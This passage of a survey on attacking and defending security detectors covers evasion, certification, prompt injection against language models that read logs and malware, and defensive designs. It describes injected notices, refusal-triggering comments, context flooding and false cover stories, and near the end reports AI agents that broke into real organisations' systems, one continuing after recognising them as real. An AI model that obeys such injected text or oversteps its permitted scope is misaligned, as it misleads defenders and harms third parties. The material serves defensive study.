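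Defenders also have to test whether a hardened detector resists attack. Some defences make the gradient useless for finding evasive inputs without eliminating those inputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference and circumvented seven of them. A test should therefore include attacks that query the detector and attacks developed on a surrogate model. If either succeeds where a gradient attack with full knowledge of the detector fails, the gradient attack was too weak to measure robustness.

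### Costly features, ensembles and query limits

A detector is harder to evade if its verdict depends on features that the attacker cannot easily alter. In the linear example, an attacker who controls only the first feature has to change it by 3.33. If the designer reduced that feature's weight from 3 to 1 and the item still scored 10 above the threshold, the attacker would have to change it by 10. If attackers can only add material, designers can also build a detector whose score never falls when a feature increases. Either restriction may reduce accuracy, because the detector can no longer make full use of evidence that a file is harmless.

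The number of features an attacker can change is a poor measure of the risk. In the BODMAS experiment, changing 17 of the 2,381 features was enough to deceive the classifier almost every time. Removing those 17 features would have blocked this attack, but Yang, Lie and Papernot did not measure how much accuracy the classifier would lose. Spreading the weights over more features, as in Sec-SVM, forces the attacker to make more changes, but Pierazzi and colleagues were able to automate them.

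An ensemble, which combines the verdicts of several models, is harder to evade mainly when the models rely on different evidence. Suppose two models each give a malicious item a score 10 above the threshold, one with weights (3, 4) and the other with weights (4, 3). Evading either model alone takes a change of length 2. Their average has weights (3.5, 3.5), and evading it takes a change of 2.02, which is barely more. If the weights were instead (5, 0) and (0, 5), evading either model alone would still take a change of 2, but evading their average would take 2.83.

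The two tree ensembles in Zaro's study were by far the most robust, possibly because of the features they used. Zaro suggests that many of their splits use features the attacker could not change in the experiment, such as the victim's replies, but says this explanation is unverified. If it is correct, a forest trained only on features the attacker controls might do much worse.

Limiting queries or returning only verdicts can hinder poisoning and also makes evasion harder. Zaro's main query attack needed up to about 170 scores for each flow, so a strict limit would have stopped it. Zaro acknowledges that real network detectors usually reveal less than the experiment assumed. Query limits do not stop attackers who rely on surrogates, such as the attacker in the drift study, who never queried the target. They are also hard to enforce when a vendor sells the detector as software, because buyers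 can test it privately.

### Certified bounds and formal verification

A certificate is a proof that no permitted change can alter the detector's verdict. A failed attack does not prove this, because a better search might succeed. For the linear detector, calculating the shortest evasive change already provides a certificate, since every change shorter than 2 leaves the item above the threshold. More complex models require an exhaustive mathematical search or a conservative bound.

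Zaro obtained exact results for the tree ensembles by writing evasion as a mixed-integer program, a set of equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. If the program has no solution, no permitted change evades the detector.

| Detector | Certified flows, limit 0.2 | Certified flows, limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | at least 99.8% | at least 98.8% |
| XGBoost | at least 100.0% (rounded) | at least 99.3% |

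The solver found 55 confirmed evasions and left 49 flows undecided. The certificates are much stronger evidence of robustness than a failed attack, but they cover at most 200 flows per attack family in each run and only the changes that Zaro permitted, so they do not rule out evasion by an attacker who can alter other features.

Flood also used formal verification to check whether neural networks satisfied the expert rules. For a rule such as "every connection with these properties is malicious", a program called Marabou either proves that the detector satisfies it or returns a counterexample. Each rule covers a whole region of possible traffic, not just traffic similar to one recorded flow. Before adversarial training, the detector satisfied none of the rules, even for a very uniform type of port scan on which it could easily score well, so high accuracy on those scans did not guarantee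 that it would detect slightly different ones.

Writing the rules takes expertise and many attempts. The solver sometimes returns impossible traffic as a counterexample, such as a connection with a negative duration, and an analyst then has to refine the rule. Some rules needed more than 40 such counterexamples before the detector satisfied them.

Verification also slows as models and rules grow. Checking one rule took 41 seconds for a network with about 44,000 parameters and five and a half hours for one with 2.8 million. Allowing each of a connection's first ten packets to travel in either direction would require 2¹⁰ = 1,024 separate checks. Flood reduced these to 16 by considering only four common patterns, which covered about 60% of the malicious training data. One rule for benign traffic covered just 7% of the training flows. A detector that satisfies every rule can therefore still lack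 guarantees for most of the traffic it receives.

Counterexamples can show defenders which changes a detector handles badly. Flood used the verifier to look for evasions of a detector trained to recognise SQL injection, an attack that sends database commands through a website. The search allowed only changes that the attacker could realistically make to their own packets. Delaying packets was the most effective change, while padding them required much larger alterations. This result applies to one small detector, but it indicates that the detector's reliance on timing deserves attention. The full search took about 12 hours per flow on a laptop.

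Randomised smoothing provides a kind of certificate that takes less computation. The detector classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority verdict. If the majority is large enough, it is very unlikely that any change within a calculated distance can reverse the verdict. When Flood applied BARS, a version of this method for network detectors, to a denial-of-service detector, the certified distances exceeded the full range of the features. Most of the noise had moved features below zero, where real traffic has no values. The certificates therefore gave little information about how the detector would handle possible changes in real traffic.

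### Robustness and unseen attack families

Developers sometimes test detectors on altered copies of known attacks in place of new ones. Zaro tested whether this is justified. In the main experiment, each detector was trained on six families of attack and tested on altered flows from the same families. The detectors were then retrained six times, each time without one family, and tested on the missing one. All results are averages over five runs, with thresholds set for a false positive rate of 1%.

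| Detector | Altered known attacks, strongest attack up to limit 0.2 | Unseen families, average | Unseen port scans | Unseen password guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 76.2% | 48.1% | 57.3% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 40.2% | 9.7% | 4.2% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 25.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Transformer | 94.6% | 22.8% | 6.9% | 2.3% |

Detection rates were 24 to 72 percentage points higher for altered attacks than for unseen families. A slightly altered flow remains close to an attack in the training data, whereas a new family may be far from all of those attacks. The random forest and XGBoost were equally robust to altered flows, so a robustness score would not have helped a buyer choose between them, even though the random forest caught almost twice the share of unseen attacks.

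All four detectors caught distributed denial-of-service attacks that were missing from their training data, probably because the other denial-of-service attacks in that data looked similar. Other results depended heavily on the training sample. The transformer caught 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. Each run had only 221 botnet test flows, but results also varied for port scans, which had over 2,300. The random forest caught more than 80% of port-scan flows in two runs and about a quarter in the other three.

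Zaro repeated the experiment with three of the detectors on the corrected CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The gaps were 16.5 percentage points for the random forest, 28.1 for XGBoost and 67.9 for the convolutional network. The gap therefore runs in the same direction, but its size depends on the dataset and model. Both datasets also come from laboratories and contain repetitive attacks. D'hooge and colleagues' simple model separated most of the attacks in an earlier corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 almost perfectly, so the high robustness scores may partly reflect unusually large differences between benign and malicious flows.

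As in the augmentation experiments, a good AUC did not guarantee good detection at the chosen threshold. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.949 on unseen port scans but caught fewer than 10% of them. Most of the scans scored higher than typical benign traffic, but not higher than the highest-scoring 1% of that traffic. Detectors trained only on benign traffic also missed most of the unseen attacks. An Isolation Forest caught 10.5% of them on average, and an autoencoder caught 4.6%.

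When Zaro trained the detectors on the earlier part of each recording and tested them on the later part, their thresholds produced false positive rates of 1.4% to 1.6% instead of the intended 1%, even without any hardening. In a network with a million flows a day, that adds roughly 4,000 to 6,000 false alerts a day.

Zaro did not test whether adversarial training improves detection of unseen families. Flood's results suggest that it can if the training examples reflect a property the attacks share. A detector trained on denial-of-service attacks and expert rules about them scored an F1 of 0.89 on password guessing against the SSH remote-login service, without having been trained on any examples of it, compared with 0.45 for an ordinarily trained detector. Both kinds of attack open many connections in quick succession, and the rules had made this property more prominent in the training data.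 Password guessing at a rate of only one attempt an hour would lack this property.

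## Misleading language models that analyse security evidence

To evade a numerical detector, an attacker has to find changes that lower its score. If the detector is a language model that reads logs, emails or program code, the attacker can also try to change its verdict by writing a few sentences.

### Evidence and instructions in the same text

Attackers write much of the text that security systems record. A web server logs the address a visitor requests, the name the visitor's browser reports and any username typed into a login form. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that anyone on the internet can fill these fields without a password. A single request can therefore carry both an attack and a message to the model that later reads the log. Malware authors likewise choose the comments and readable strings in their programs. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a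 study of phishing detection, explains that phishing pages can contain text that visitors do not notice but a model still processes.

The model processes this text and the operator's instructions as one stream, so it has no built-in way to distinguish them. According to McHugh (2026) in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre regards the common comparison between prompt injection and SQL injection as dangerous. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing commands and data to the database separately. In the Centre's view, the comparison leads defenders to expect a similar fix for language models, where some of the risk may never go away.

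An attacker can mislead a model without giving it any instructions, for example by falsely stating that a program belongs to a well-known security product. The model may do exactly what the operator asked and still reach the wrong verdict because it treats the false statement as evidence. A filter that looks for commands will not detect this kind of text.

Attackers may have any of four aims:

| Aim | What the added text does | Possible result |
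|---|---|---|
| False benign verdict | Declares the item harmless or offers an innocent explanation | The attack raises no alert |
| Refusal | Contains a request that the model's safety training makes it decline | The analysis stops early |
| Exhausted or diluted context | Surrounds the malicious part with a large amount of other text | The model never receives the malicious part or gives it little weight |
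| Wrong summary or remediation | Changes which facts the model reports or which response it recommends | An analyst acts on a misleading account |

Making the model refuse or run out of context helps an attacker only if the surrounding software lets an item through when the model returns no valid verdict.

### Attempts in real malware and email

*Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 malware samples that Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected from January 2025 to July 2026. The samples belong to four families, all of which contain text meant to influence AI analysis. The earliest, FRUITSHELL, is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It begins with a comment, addressed to AI tools, that describes the script as performing a harmless task, but the script contains no code for that task. Over the next 15 months, Talos found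 the identical comment in nine other scripts from at least four different actors. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Help Net Security, 2026) adds that Talos traced one such technique to an instructor who teaches simulated attacks. The technique appeared in unrelated malware within 12 months of its first confirmed use in the wild.

In September 2026, ESET's *GuardBreaker* described an attempt to make language models refuse to analyse a malicious script. UAC-0099, a group aligned with Russia, had used the script to install malware in an attack on a target in Ukraine. An unrelated comment in the code asked for help building a weapon, which language models normally refuse to give. The group had earlier written malware that checks for well-known analysis tools, so the comment fits its habits.

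ESET also cites other companies' reports on malicious software packages. Some packages contained forged system instructions along with material likely to trigger a refusal, and one contained text instructing any model that read it to report the package as clean. Another repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious code, apparently to fill the context window, the amount of text a model can process at once. The security company Sublime found long harmless passages in phishing emails, including a whole romance novel, in type too small for people to see. A Sublime engineer told IT Brew he had seen a few dozen different cases in one week.

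All of this is evidence of attempts. The engineer had not seen the hidden passages work, and ESET's discovery does not show that any scanner stopped reading. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample, documented by Check Point in 2025, that failed because the model recognised the instruction and refused to follow it. Talos reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, but this does not measure how often products in use have been wrong.

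As with poisoning and evasion, successful attempts may go unnoticed. Cisco, ESET and Sublime all sell security products and benefit from public concern about new threats. But Talos has published CAIRN, the tool it uses to find such samples, so other researchers can repeat at least that part of its work.

### Safety notices and very large files

Cloudflare (2026), another security vendor, found scripts on its network that contained thousands of lines of notices to AI tools, written in several languages. To measure the effect of such notices, it took 100 scripts it knew to be malicious or abusive and added varying numbers of comments claiming that the code was safe. It then made 18,400 calls to seven language models, asking for verdicts on the scripts. Cloudflare identifies the models only by number.

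| Condition | Malicious scripts detected |
|---|---|
| No added comments, average of all models | 67.3% |
| Comments make up less than 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Comments make up more than 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files under 500 kilobytes | nearly 100% |
| Files over 3 megabytes, whatever the comments | 12–18% |

The second and third rows probably overstate the effect of the comments, because the share of a file they make up depends on the file's size. Ten kilobytes of comments make up 10% of a 100-kilobyte file but only 0.3% of a 3-megabyte one. Files with a low share are therefore more often large, and the models miss large files anyway, while files with a high share are more often small ones, which the models nearly always catch.

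A comparison by number of comments avoids this problem. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the scripts without comments but only 67% when they contained as few as 20. At 1,000 comments, the comments began to aid detection instead, and another cheap model's detection rate rose to 91%. In an earlier Cloudflare test on short extracts of about 1,500 words, the comments mostly made detection more likely. A company that tested its analyser only on short extracts could therefore wrongly conclude that it was safe.

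File size had a much larger effect than the comments. Cloudflare explains that large bundles of legitimate library code either push the malicious lines out of the context window or, when everything fits, dilute them. Ordinary developers bundle libraries too, so a defender cannot treat size alone as suspicious. All 100 scripts were malicious, so the experiment could not measure how many harmless scripts the models would flag.

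### Classifying logs and summarising them

Pandey and Bhujang tested the same attacks on three tasks: classifying a log entry, summarising it and recommending a response. They used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and generated 200 artificial log entries for each condition, 120 of them malicious. They added one of four kinds of text to a field that an outsider controls in each malicious entry. An attack on a summary counted as successful if the model accepted the injected text, left out the attack or concluded without justification that the entry was benign.

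The first figure in each cell is the success rate without any defence. The second is the rate when the prompt marked the fields as untrusted and the model's answer had to follow a fixed template.

| Added text | Classification | Summary | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order to disregard instructions | 0% → 0% | 7% → 0% | 9% → 1% |
| False claim of authority | 68% → 33% | 49% → 24% | 34% → 20% |
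| Imitation of the system's own formatting | 17% → 16% | 96% → 38% | 39% → 10% |
| Order made to look like encoded data | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

The zeros in the last row serve as a control. If the model had simply been bad at recognising these attacks, it would have made mistakes there too, so the other failures must come mostly from the wording of the added text.

Direct orders are the best-known form of prompt injection, and a defender who tested only these would have found almost nothing wrong. Pandey and Bhujang also wrote a program that imitated a language model's behaviour as older studies described it. The program predicted that 92% of direct orders would succeed in classification, but 0% succeeded against the real model, so simulated results are a poor substitute for testing the model in use.

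Summaries were the most vulnerable because a model can mislead a reader without stating anything false. In the 96% case, the model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act, but no summary contained an explicit benign label. Software that checked for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of these failures.

The margin of error is about 7 to 9 percentage points, which is small compared with the main differences. A greater limitation is that the study uses only one old model and artificial logs. Newer models may do better, but the tasks would plausibly rank the same way, because writing a summary involves more decisions than assigning a label.

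A model that can also act may run a wrong command instead of only making a wrong recommendation. *LogJack* (2026) tested models that diagnose faults from cloud logs and can run commands to repair them. Llama 3.3 70B ran commands injected into the logs word for word in 86.2% of the trials in which it could act. An attacker needs little access to inject a command, because applications commonly copy a user's input into the log when it causes an error.

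### Cover stories in malware

Choi and colleagues tested whether a false explanation can mislead a language model when an order fails. They used 50 malicious Windows programs, 35 of which Gemini 2.5 Pro rated malicious. They left each program's code unchanged but added a section of text that the computer never executes. The text presented the program as part of a genuine security product and gave innocent reasons for its suspicious functions.

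| Model | Rated benign with the story | Rated anything other than malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 of 35 | 25 of 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 35 | 15 of 35 |

On the same 35 programs, direct orders to Gemini 2.5 Pro never produced a benign verdict. Simply claiming that the program was for academic purposes worked 40.0% of the time, and a story that explained the suspicious functions worked 82.9% of the time, even without matching metadata. The story was plausible because security software does record keystrokes, inspect other programs and start automatically.

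The other two models are newer, and the story did not completely mislead either. They mostly rated the affected files suspicious, which may still delay an investigation if analysts first open the files rated malicious. However, the last column overstates the story's effect on these models. The 35 programs are those that Gemini originally rated malicious, and the other models might have rated some of them only suspicious even without the story. GPT-5.5 Pro rated at least nine files suspicious both with and without the story. Each model rated each file only once, so some differences may be random.

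The attack worked less well on Linux malware. Gemini rated 16 of 40 programs benign, and the other two models rated none benign and almost all malicious. Many of these programs infect routers and similar devices, which makes a story about office security software less believable.

### Keeping claims apart from verified facts

The simplest defence is to mark which text is evidence and tell the model not to follow instructions in it. In the log study, such markings alone reduced the average success rate across all attacks and tasks from 26.6% to 17.3%. Also removing suspicious phrases lowered it to 13.2%, and combining the markings with fixed answer templates lowered it to 11.8%. However, false claims of authority succeeded in 33% of classifications when the markings were combined with a template, compared with 15% with markings alone.

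Choi and colleagues wrote a more sceptical prompt for malware analysis, telling Gemini 2.5 Pro that strings and metadata come from the attacker and that any claims in a file about the file itself need checking. False benign verdicts fell from 29 of 35 to 15 of 35, but a product that passed 43% of known malware as harmless would still be unusable.

Even with a warning in the prompt, the model must work out which claims are true, and often it cannot. Choi and colleagues therefore propose that ordinary software check the claims first. For a Windows program, this software can verify the digital signature, compare the signer with the company named in the file, and look up the product's usual size and version numbers. The model would then receive each claim marked as verified, unverified or contradicted. InjectDefuser, the defence that *Clouding the Mirror* proposes for phishing pages, similarly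 looks up information in a list of approved sites. It also uses a stricter prompt and checks the model's output. Verification cannot settle every case, because much legitimate software is unsigned and many small companies are not on any list.

For some tasks, the model does not have to read live evidence. *Semantic-Aware Parsing for Security Logs* (2025) presents Matryoshka, a system in which a language model writes small programs that split log lines into fields. Those programs then process the logs without the model, so text in a new log entry cannot influence it. Malicious text in the sample logs could still affect the programs the model writes, but an engineer can inspect them before using them. Matryoshka only organises the logs, so another system or a person has to decide which entries are malicious.

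### Refusals, warning signs and special training

A defender can stop attackers from benefiting from a model's refusal by adding a rule in the software around the model. The software accepts a benign verdict only if the answer is complete and the model received the whole file, and it sends everything else to a sandbox or an analyst. A comment that provokes a refusal then draws attention to the file. Cloudflare left malformed answers out of its statistics, which is reasonable in an experiment, but a working system has to handle them.

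An attacker could exploit the rule to create more work for analysts. If the model refused to analyse or only partly read 1% of 20,000 files a day, analysts would have 200 more files to examine each day. Splitting large files into parts makes incomplete readings less common but increases false alarms. If the model wrongly flags 1% of harmless parts and its errors are independent, a harmless file in 30 parts has a 1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26% chance of raising an alert. Malicious code spread over several parts may also look harmless in each of them.

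Injected text can itself be a sign of an attack, because few ordinary programs contain messages to a malware analyst's AI tool. Talos's CAIRN searches file metadata for such text without downloading or running the malware. Fetterman argues that the text can always be detected because it must be readable, but readable text is not necessarily recognisable as an attack. A cover story may contain only a company name and a product description, which also appear in genuine software.

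Filters that search for injections have a mixed record on security data. *LogJack* tested guardrails from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and an open-source classifier, and found that log formatting defeated all the checks on incoming text. A filter may still help to raise suspicion, as long as the absence of a match is not treated as evidence that a file is safe. Some matches will be innocent, such as a security newsletter that quotes an injection.

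Another approach is to train the model to resist. Ali, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *SecureCAI*, wrote principles for security work, such as never following commands found in the evidence. They then collected pairs of answers in which one follows the principles and the other breaks them. A method called direct preference optimisation trains the model on each pair by minimising

−log σ(β[log(π(*w*) / π₀(*w*)) − log(π(*l*) / π₀(*l*))]).

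Here π(*w*) and π(*l*) are the probabilities the model gives to the better and the worse answer, and π₀ denotes the corresponding probabilities in a fixed reference model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the training reacts to a difference. The expression shrinks as the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

Ali and colleagues report that the share of successful attacks fell from 80.4% to 4.3%, while accuracy on ordinary security tasks rose from 91.5% to 95.1%. However, the paper gives 51,750 as both the number of training pairs and the number of test attacks, so the model may have been tested on attacks it was trained on. The paper does not name the base model, which followed 91.6% of direct injections and so seems to have been unusually easy to mislead. The printed training formula also subtracts a term that should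 be added, which is probably a misprint. Used as written, the formula would make unsafe answers more likely.

The results on four kinds of attack that were absent from training are better evidence. These attacks succeeded 7.9% of the time against SecureCAI, compared with 50.5% after standard training with general principles. Ali and colleagues list attacks designed to evade SecureCAI among their tests, but give few details of how those attacks worked. All six main attack categories involve some form of injection or hidden trigger, so the results provide little evidence about cover stories that contain only false facts.

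### Attackers who revise their text

Both Choi and colleagues and Pandey and Bhujang tested prompts only against texts written in advance. A real attacker who can see or guess the verdict may try again with different words.

*CAITLYN* (2026) tested this on a system that protects general-purpose AI agents, not security analysts, and writes its own rules for recognising injections. The attacker could read the rules and had up to five attempts to rewrite each input, learning after each attempt only whether it had been blocked. Of 113 inputs that the rules had stopped, 50 contained a target that the attacker could not reword without giving up the attack. Another 38 got through after rewriting. The researchers then fed these 38 back to the system so that it could write new rules, which work until the attacker adapts again.

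In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) applied a similar test to security alerts. He simulated a technology company with 200 employees, 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. A detection system combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model then decided which alerts to close. The prompt included an instruction to treat every field as untrusted data.

The models were unreliable even without interference. They closed about 90% of the false alerts, but also left 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks without an alert, depending on the model. Fixed texts that resembled instructions caused Gemini 3.1 flash-lite to close only one additional case and Gemini 4 to close none.

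In the next test, another language model acted as the attacker. It wrote text for fields that a real intruder controls, received only the verdict and tried again. Most of the texts that worked were plausible excuses, such as an invented reason for maintenance work.

| Result | Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks closed without any added text | 19 of 46 | 4 of 28 |
| Remaining attacks closed at the first attempt | 22% | 17% |
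| Remaining attacks closed after all attempts | 56% (eight attempts) | 17% (four attempts) |
| The same, with limits on what the model may close | 30% | 8% |

Including the mistakes it made unprompted, flash-lite closed about 34 of the 46 attacks (74%). Gemini 4 closed about 8 of 28. The stronger model was clearly harder to mislead, and further attempts did not help the attacker, although four attempts on 24 attacks is a small test.

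The limits in the last row come from a fixed rule that lets the model close an alert only if its stated confidence is at least 0.9 and the detection system's risk score is below 0.9. Stated confidence is a weak safeguard. When Canale trained a smaller model for the same job, it gave a confidence of 0.9 with every answer, so the confidence requirement had no effect. Requiring the model to cite its evidence would not have been enough either, because the models closed real attacks even though every event their answers cited was in the evidence.

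### Detectors that do not read the text

Canale obtained much better results by relying on the language model to judge fewer attacks. In the complete system, rules and statistical models first linked signals about the same people, devices and programs. Severe or high-risk alerts went straight to analysts. Over three simulated periods, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of these reached analysts regardless of the model's output. Gemini 4 reduced false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day and filtered out none of the other 25 attacks.

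The adaptive attacker then targeted seven of the attacks that depended on the model, with four rounds of attempts at each. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert in two cases, but both attacks had also raised another alert that the attacker could not influence, so no attack disappeared completely. Seven cases are too few to show that the design is safe, because an attacker with a true success rate of 35% would still fail in all seven about one time in 20.

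Results were worse in three new simulated periods, where the model hid four attacks without any help from an attacker. The rules also worked poorly on types of attack that Canale had not used to tune them, finding only 14 of 81. Keeping the final decision away from a language model does not help when the earlier stages miss an attack.

A second detector helps most if it relies on different evidence from the first, as with the models in an ensemble. Microsoft's Windows Defender originally detected 39 of the 50 programs in the study by Choi and colleagues, but missed 10 of those 39 after the cover story was added. Defender does not interpret the story, but the added section and metadata had changed the file enough to disturb its pattern matching. If Gemini 2.5 Pro and Defender failed independently, about 22% of the programs would get past both (0.857 × 0.256).

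Observing what a program does would avoid this weakness, because a cover story written for a language model does not disguise the program's network connections or changes to files. Juraj Janosik of ESET recommends behavioural analysis, sandboxing and reputation checks alongside AI in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026), and notes that some of these may be cheaper and more reliable than a complex model. ESET sells such layers, but the experiments by Canale and by Choi and colleagues support the same advice. Sandboxing can still miss malware that stays inactive when it detects a sandbox.

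## How AI defences can be turned to attack or cause harm themselves

A security tool can itself cause harm. Attackers can use it, a false alarm can make it block legitimate work, and a tool that acts on its own can attack systems outside its assignment. A measure against one of these risks may not reduce the others. For example, restricting who can buy a tool doesn't stop it from disconnecting the wrong machine.

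### Tools that serve both sides

Software that produces attack samples can train a detector, but it can also help an attacker find out what the detector misses. NetDiffuser, the diffusion model that makes adversarial traffic, is an example. Generators built only for augmentation carry a smaller risk, which Kanchi and colleagues discuss in their ethics statement. Their generators produce rows of feature values, not files or traffic. Kanchi and colleagues consider the potential for misuse limited because they offer no method for turning a row back into a working attack and expect that doing so would be difficult. They acknowledge that an attacker could train a surrogate model on generated records and use it to prepare evasive inputs, but they believe the benefits outweigh the harm and have released their code, data and models.

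Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a row of features that evades a detector need not correspond to any working file, which supports the argument about feature space. That argument is less reassuring for generators that write packet headers, such as NetSSM, because their output is much closer to traffic that a machine could send. An attacker with a few hundred labelled records could more realistically use the generators that Kanchi and colleagues tested to improve a surrogate, an imitation of the target detector, just as a defender would use them to improve a detector, and with the same risk of making it worse. Where good public data and trained classifiers already exist, as they do for Windows malware, a generator probably adds little to what an attacker can download.

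Language models that find flaws in software are a bigger concern because they work on real programs. The testing company Irregular found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could discover and exploit several zero-day vulnerabilities, which are previously unknown flaws. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, some were in widely used software and mobile devices, and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had missed them. A model can reach the "Critical" level on OpenAI's risk scale by finding and exploiting such flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. OpenAI assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower "High" level.

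Finding a flaw takes much the same work whether the goal is to repair it or exploit it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used advanced models for defence, to search its own research platform for configuration errors. It also measures how well the same kind of model can carry out attacks.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from its hardest test so far, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It had strong security controls and, unlike AISI's earlier networks, no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research department. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs below, and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the number of runs.

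| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | | |

Several conditions favoured the models. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, and nobody was monitoring the network or responding to alerts. A Windows feature that protects credentials was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also let the models reach internal services from the start, so the test shows only what they can do after gaining a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test the models with and without this initial access in the next version.

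The results could also understate the danger. AISI regards them as a minimum and had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees no proof that AI can reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, and no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But the NCSC warns that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

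### When a defence blocks the wrong target

A false alert wastes analysts' time, but a detector that can lock accounts, quarantine files or disconnect machines does direct damage when it is wrong, and an attacker may provoke such errors on purpose. Many login systems, for instance, lock an account after several wrong passwords, so anyone who knows a username can lock out its owner. Attackers can abuse a learned detector in the same way if they can make a legitimate user's activity look malicious. The poisoning attack by Yang, Wang and colleagues made detectors classify harmless, unaltered programs as malware. If such a detector quarantined files automatically, its users would lose working software.

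Whether to block something automatically depends on the probability *p* that it is an attack, the cost *C* of a wrong block and the loss *L* from a missed attack. Blocking does harm only if the item is legitimate, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Allowing the item has an expected cost of *pL*. Blocking is the cheaper choice if

*pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a wrong block does 1 unit of harm and a missed attack does 9, the threshold for blocking is an attack probability of 1 / (1 + 9) = 10%. At exactly 10%, blocking and allowing both do 0.9 units of harm on average.

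When attacks are rare, *p* can be far below this threshold, even if the threshold seems low. In the example network with a million flows a day, only 99 of 10,098 alerts were true, so blocking on every alert would be worthwhile only if a missed attack did at least 101 times as much harm as a wrong block. The operator also needs a calibrated probability, because the raw score of a detector trained on balanced classes can be far too high.

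The rule also assumes that a block prevents the entire loss. If it prevents only a share *e* of the loss, because the attacker has another way in, the threshold becomes *C* / (*C* + *eL*). With *e* = 0.5, the threshold rises from 10% to about 18%.

An attacker can lower the probability that an alert is real by provoking false alarms. Suppose a system raises 100 alerts a day and half of them are real attacks. Blocking all 100 causes 50 units of damage and prevents a loss of 450. Without breaking into anything, an attacker then provokes another 900 alarms against legitimate users. Only 5% of the alerts are now real, which is below the threshold for blocking. A system that still assumed 50% would block all 1,000 and cause 950 units of damage to prevent the same loss of 450.

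Operators can use milder responses, such as asking a user for a second proof of identity, which does much less harm than locking the account. If this reduces *C* from 1 to 0.1 and is as effective as a block, the threshold falls to about 1%. Automatic blocks can also expire after a short time. Limiting the number of blocks stops a flood of alarms from shutting down a whole company, but attackers could use up the limit with decoys before the real attack. Alerts beyond the limit must therefore go to an analyst.

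Analysts could also review each case before any block takes effect. Suppose a review costs *R*, the analyst always decides correctly, and an attack causes a share *d* of its total loss during the review. The expected cost of a review is then *R* + *pdL*. The table uses *C* = 1, *L* = 9 and *R* = 0.2.

| Share of the loss that occurs during the review | Allow if *p* is | Ask an analyst if *p* is | Block automatically if *p* is |
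|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | below 2.2% | 2.2% to 80% | above 80% |
| 50% | below 4.4% | 4.4% to 14.5% | above 14.5% |
| 90% | below 10% | never | above 10% |

Analysts should handle most of the uncertain cases if attacks are slow, but human review is useless and the original rule applies if attacks do nearly all their damage before anyone can react. The fastest successful run in the Zero Energy test took 5 hours and 18 minutes, which would give a staffed operations centre some time to intervene. The centre would have much less time against an attacker who needs only a few minutes to destroy data after gaining control.

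### Agents that exceed their scope

A security agent is a language model that can use tools and run commands on its own. An agent that tests a network must be able to attack it, so whether it is testing or breaking in depends on which systems it attacks.

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models had been told to find information hidden in a fictional network and that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left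 a connection open. The models had received their usual safety training but ran without the misuse filters and monitoring used with the public versions.

| Model | Runs | Result | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of company data | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Its malicious software package ran on 15 real systems | Wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation |
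| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into one company's application after scanning about 9,000 targets | Stopped |

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were pursuing their assigned task and mostly believed the targets were part of it. That reading is reasonable for the early stages, but it fits less well with Opus 4.7, which continued after identifying the systems as real in its written reasoning. Anthropic also criticises how far Mythos 5 went. Only the newest model stopped, which may be a sign of progress, although Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

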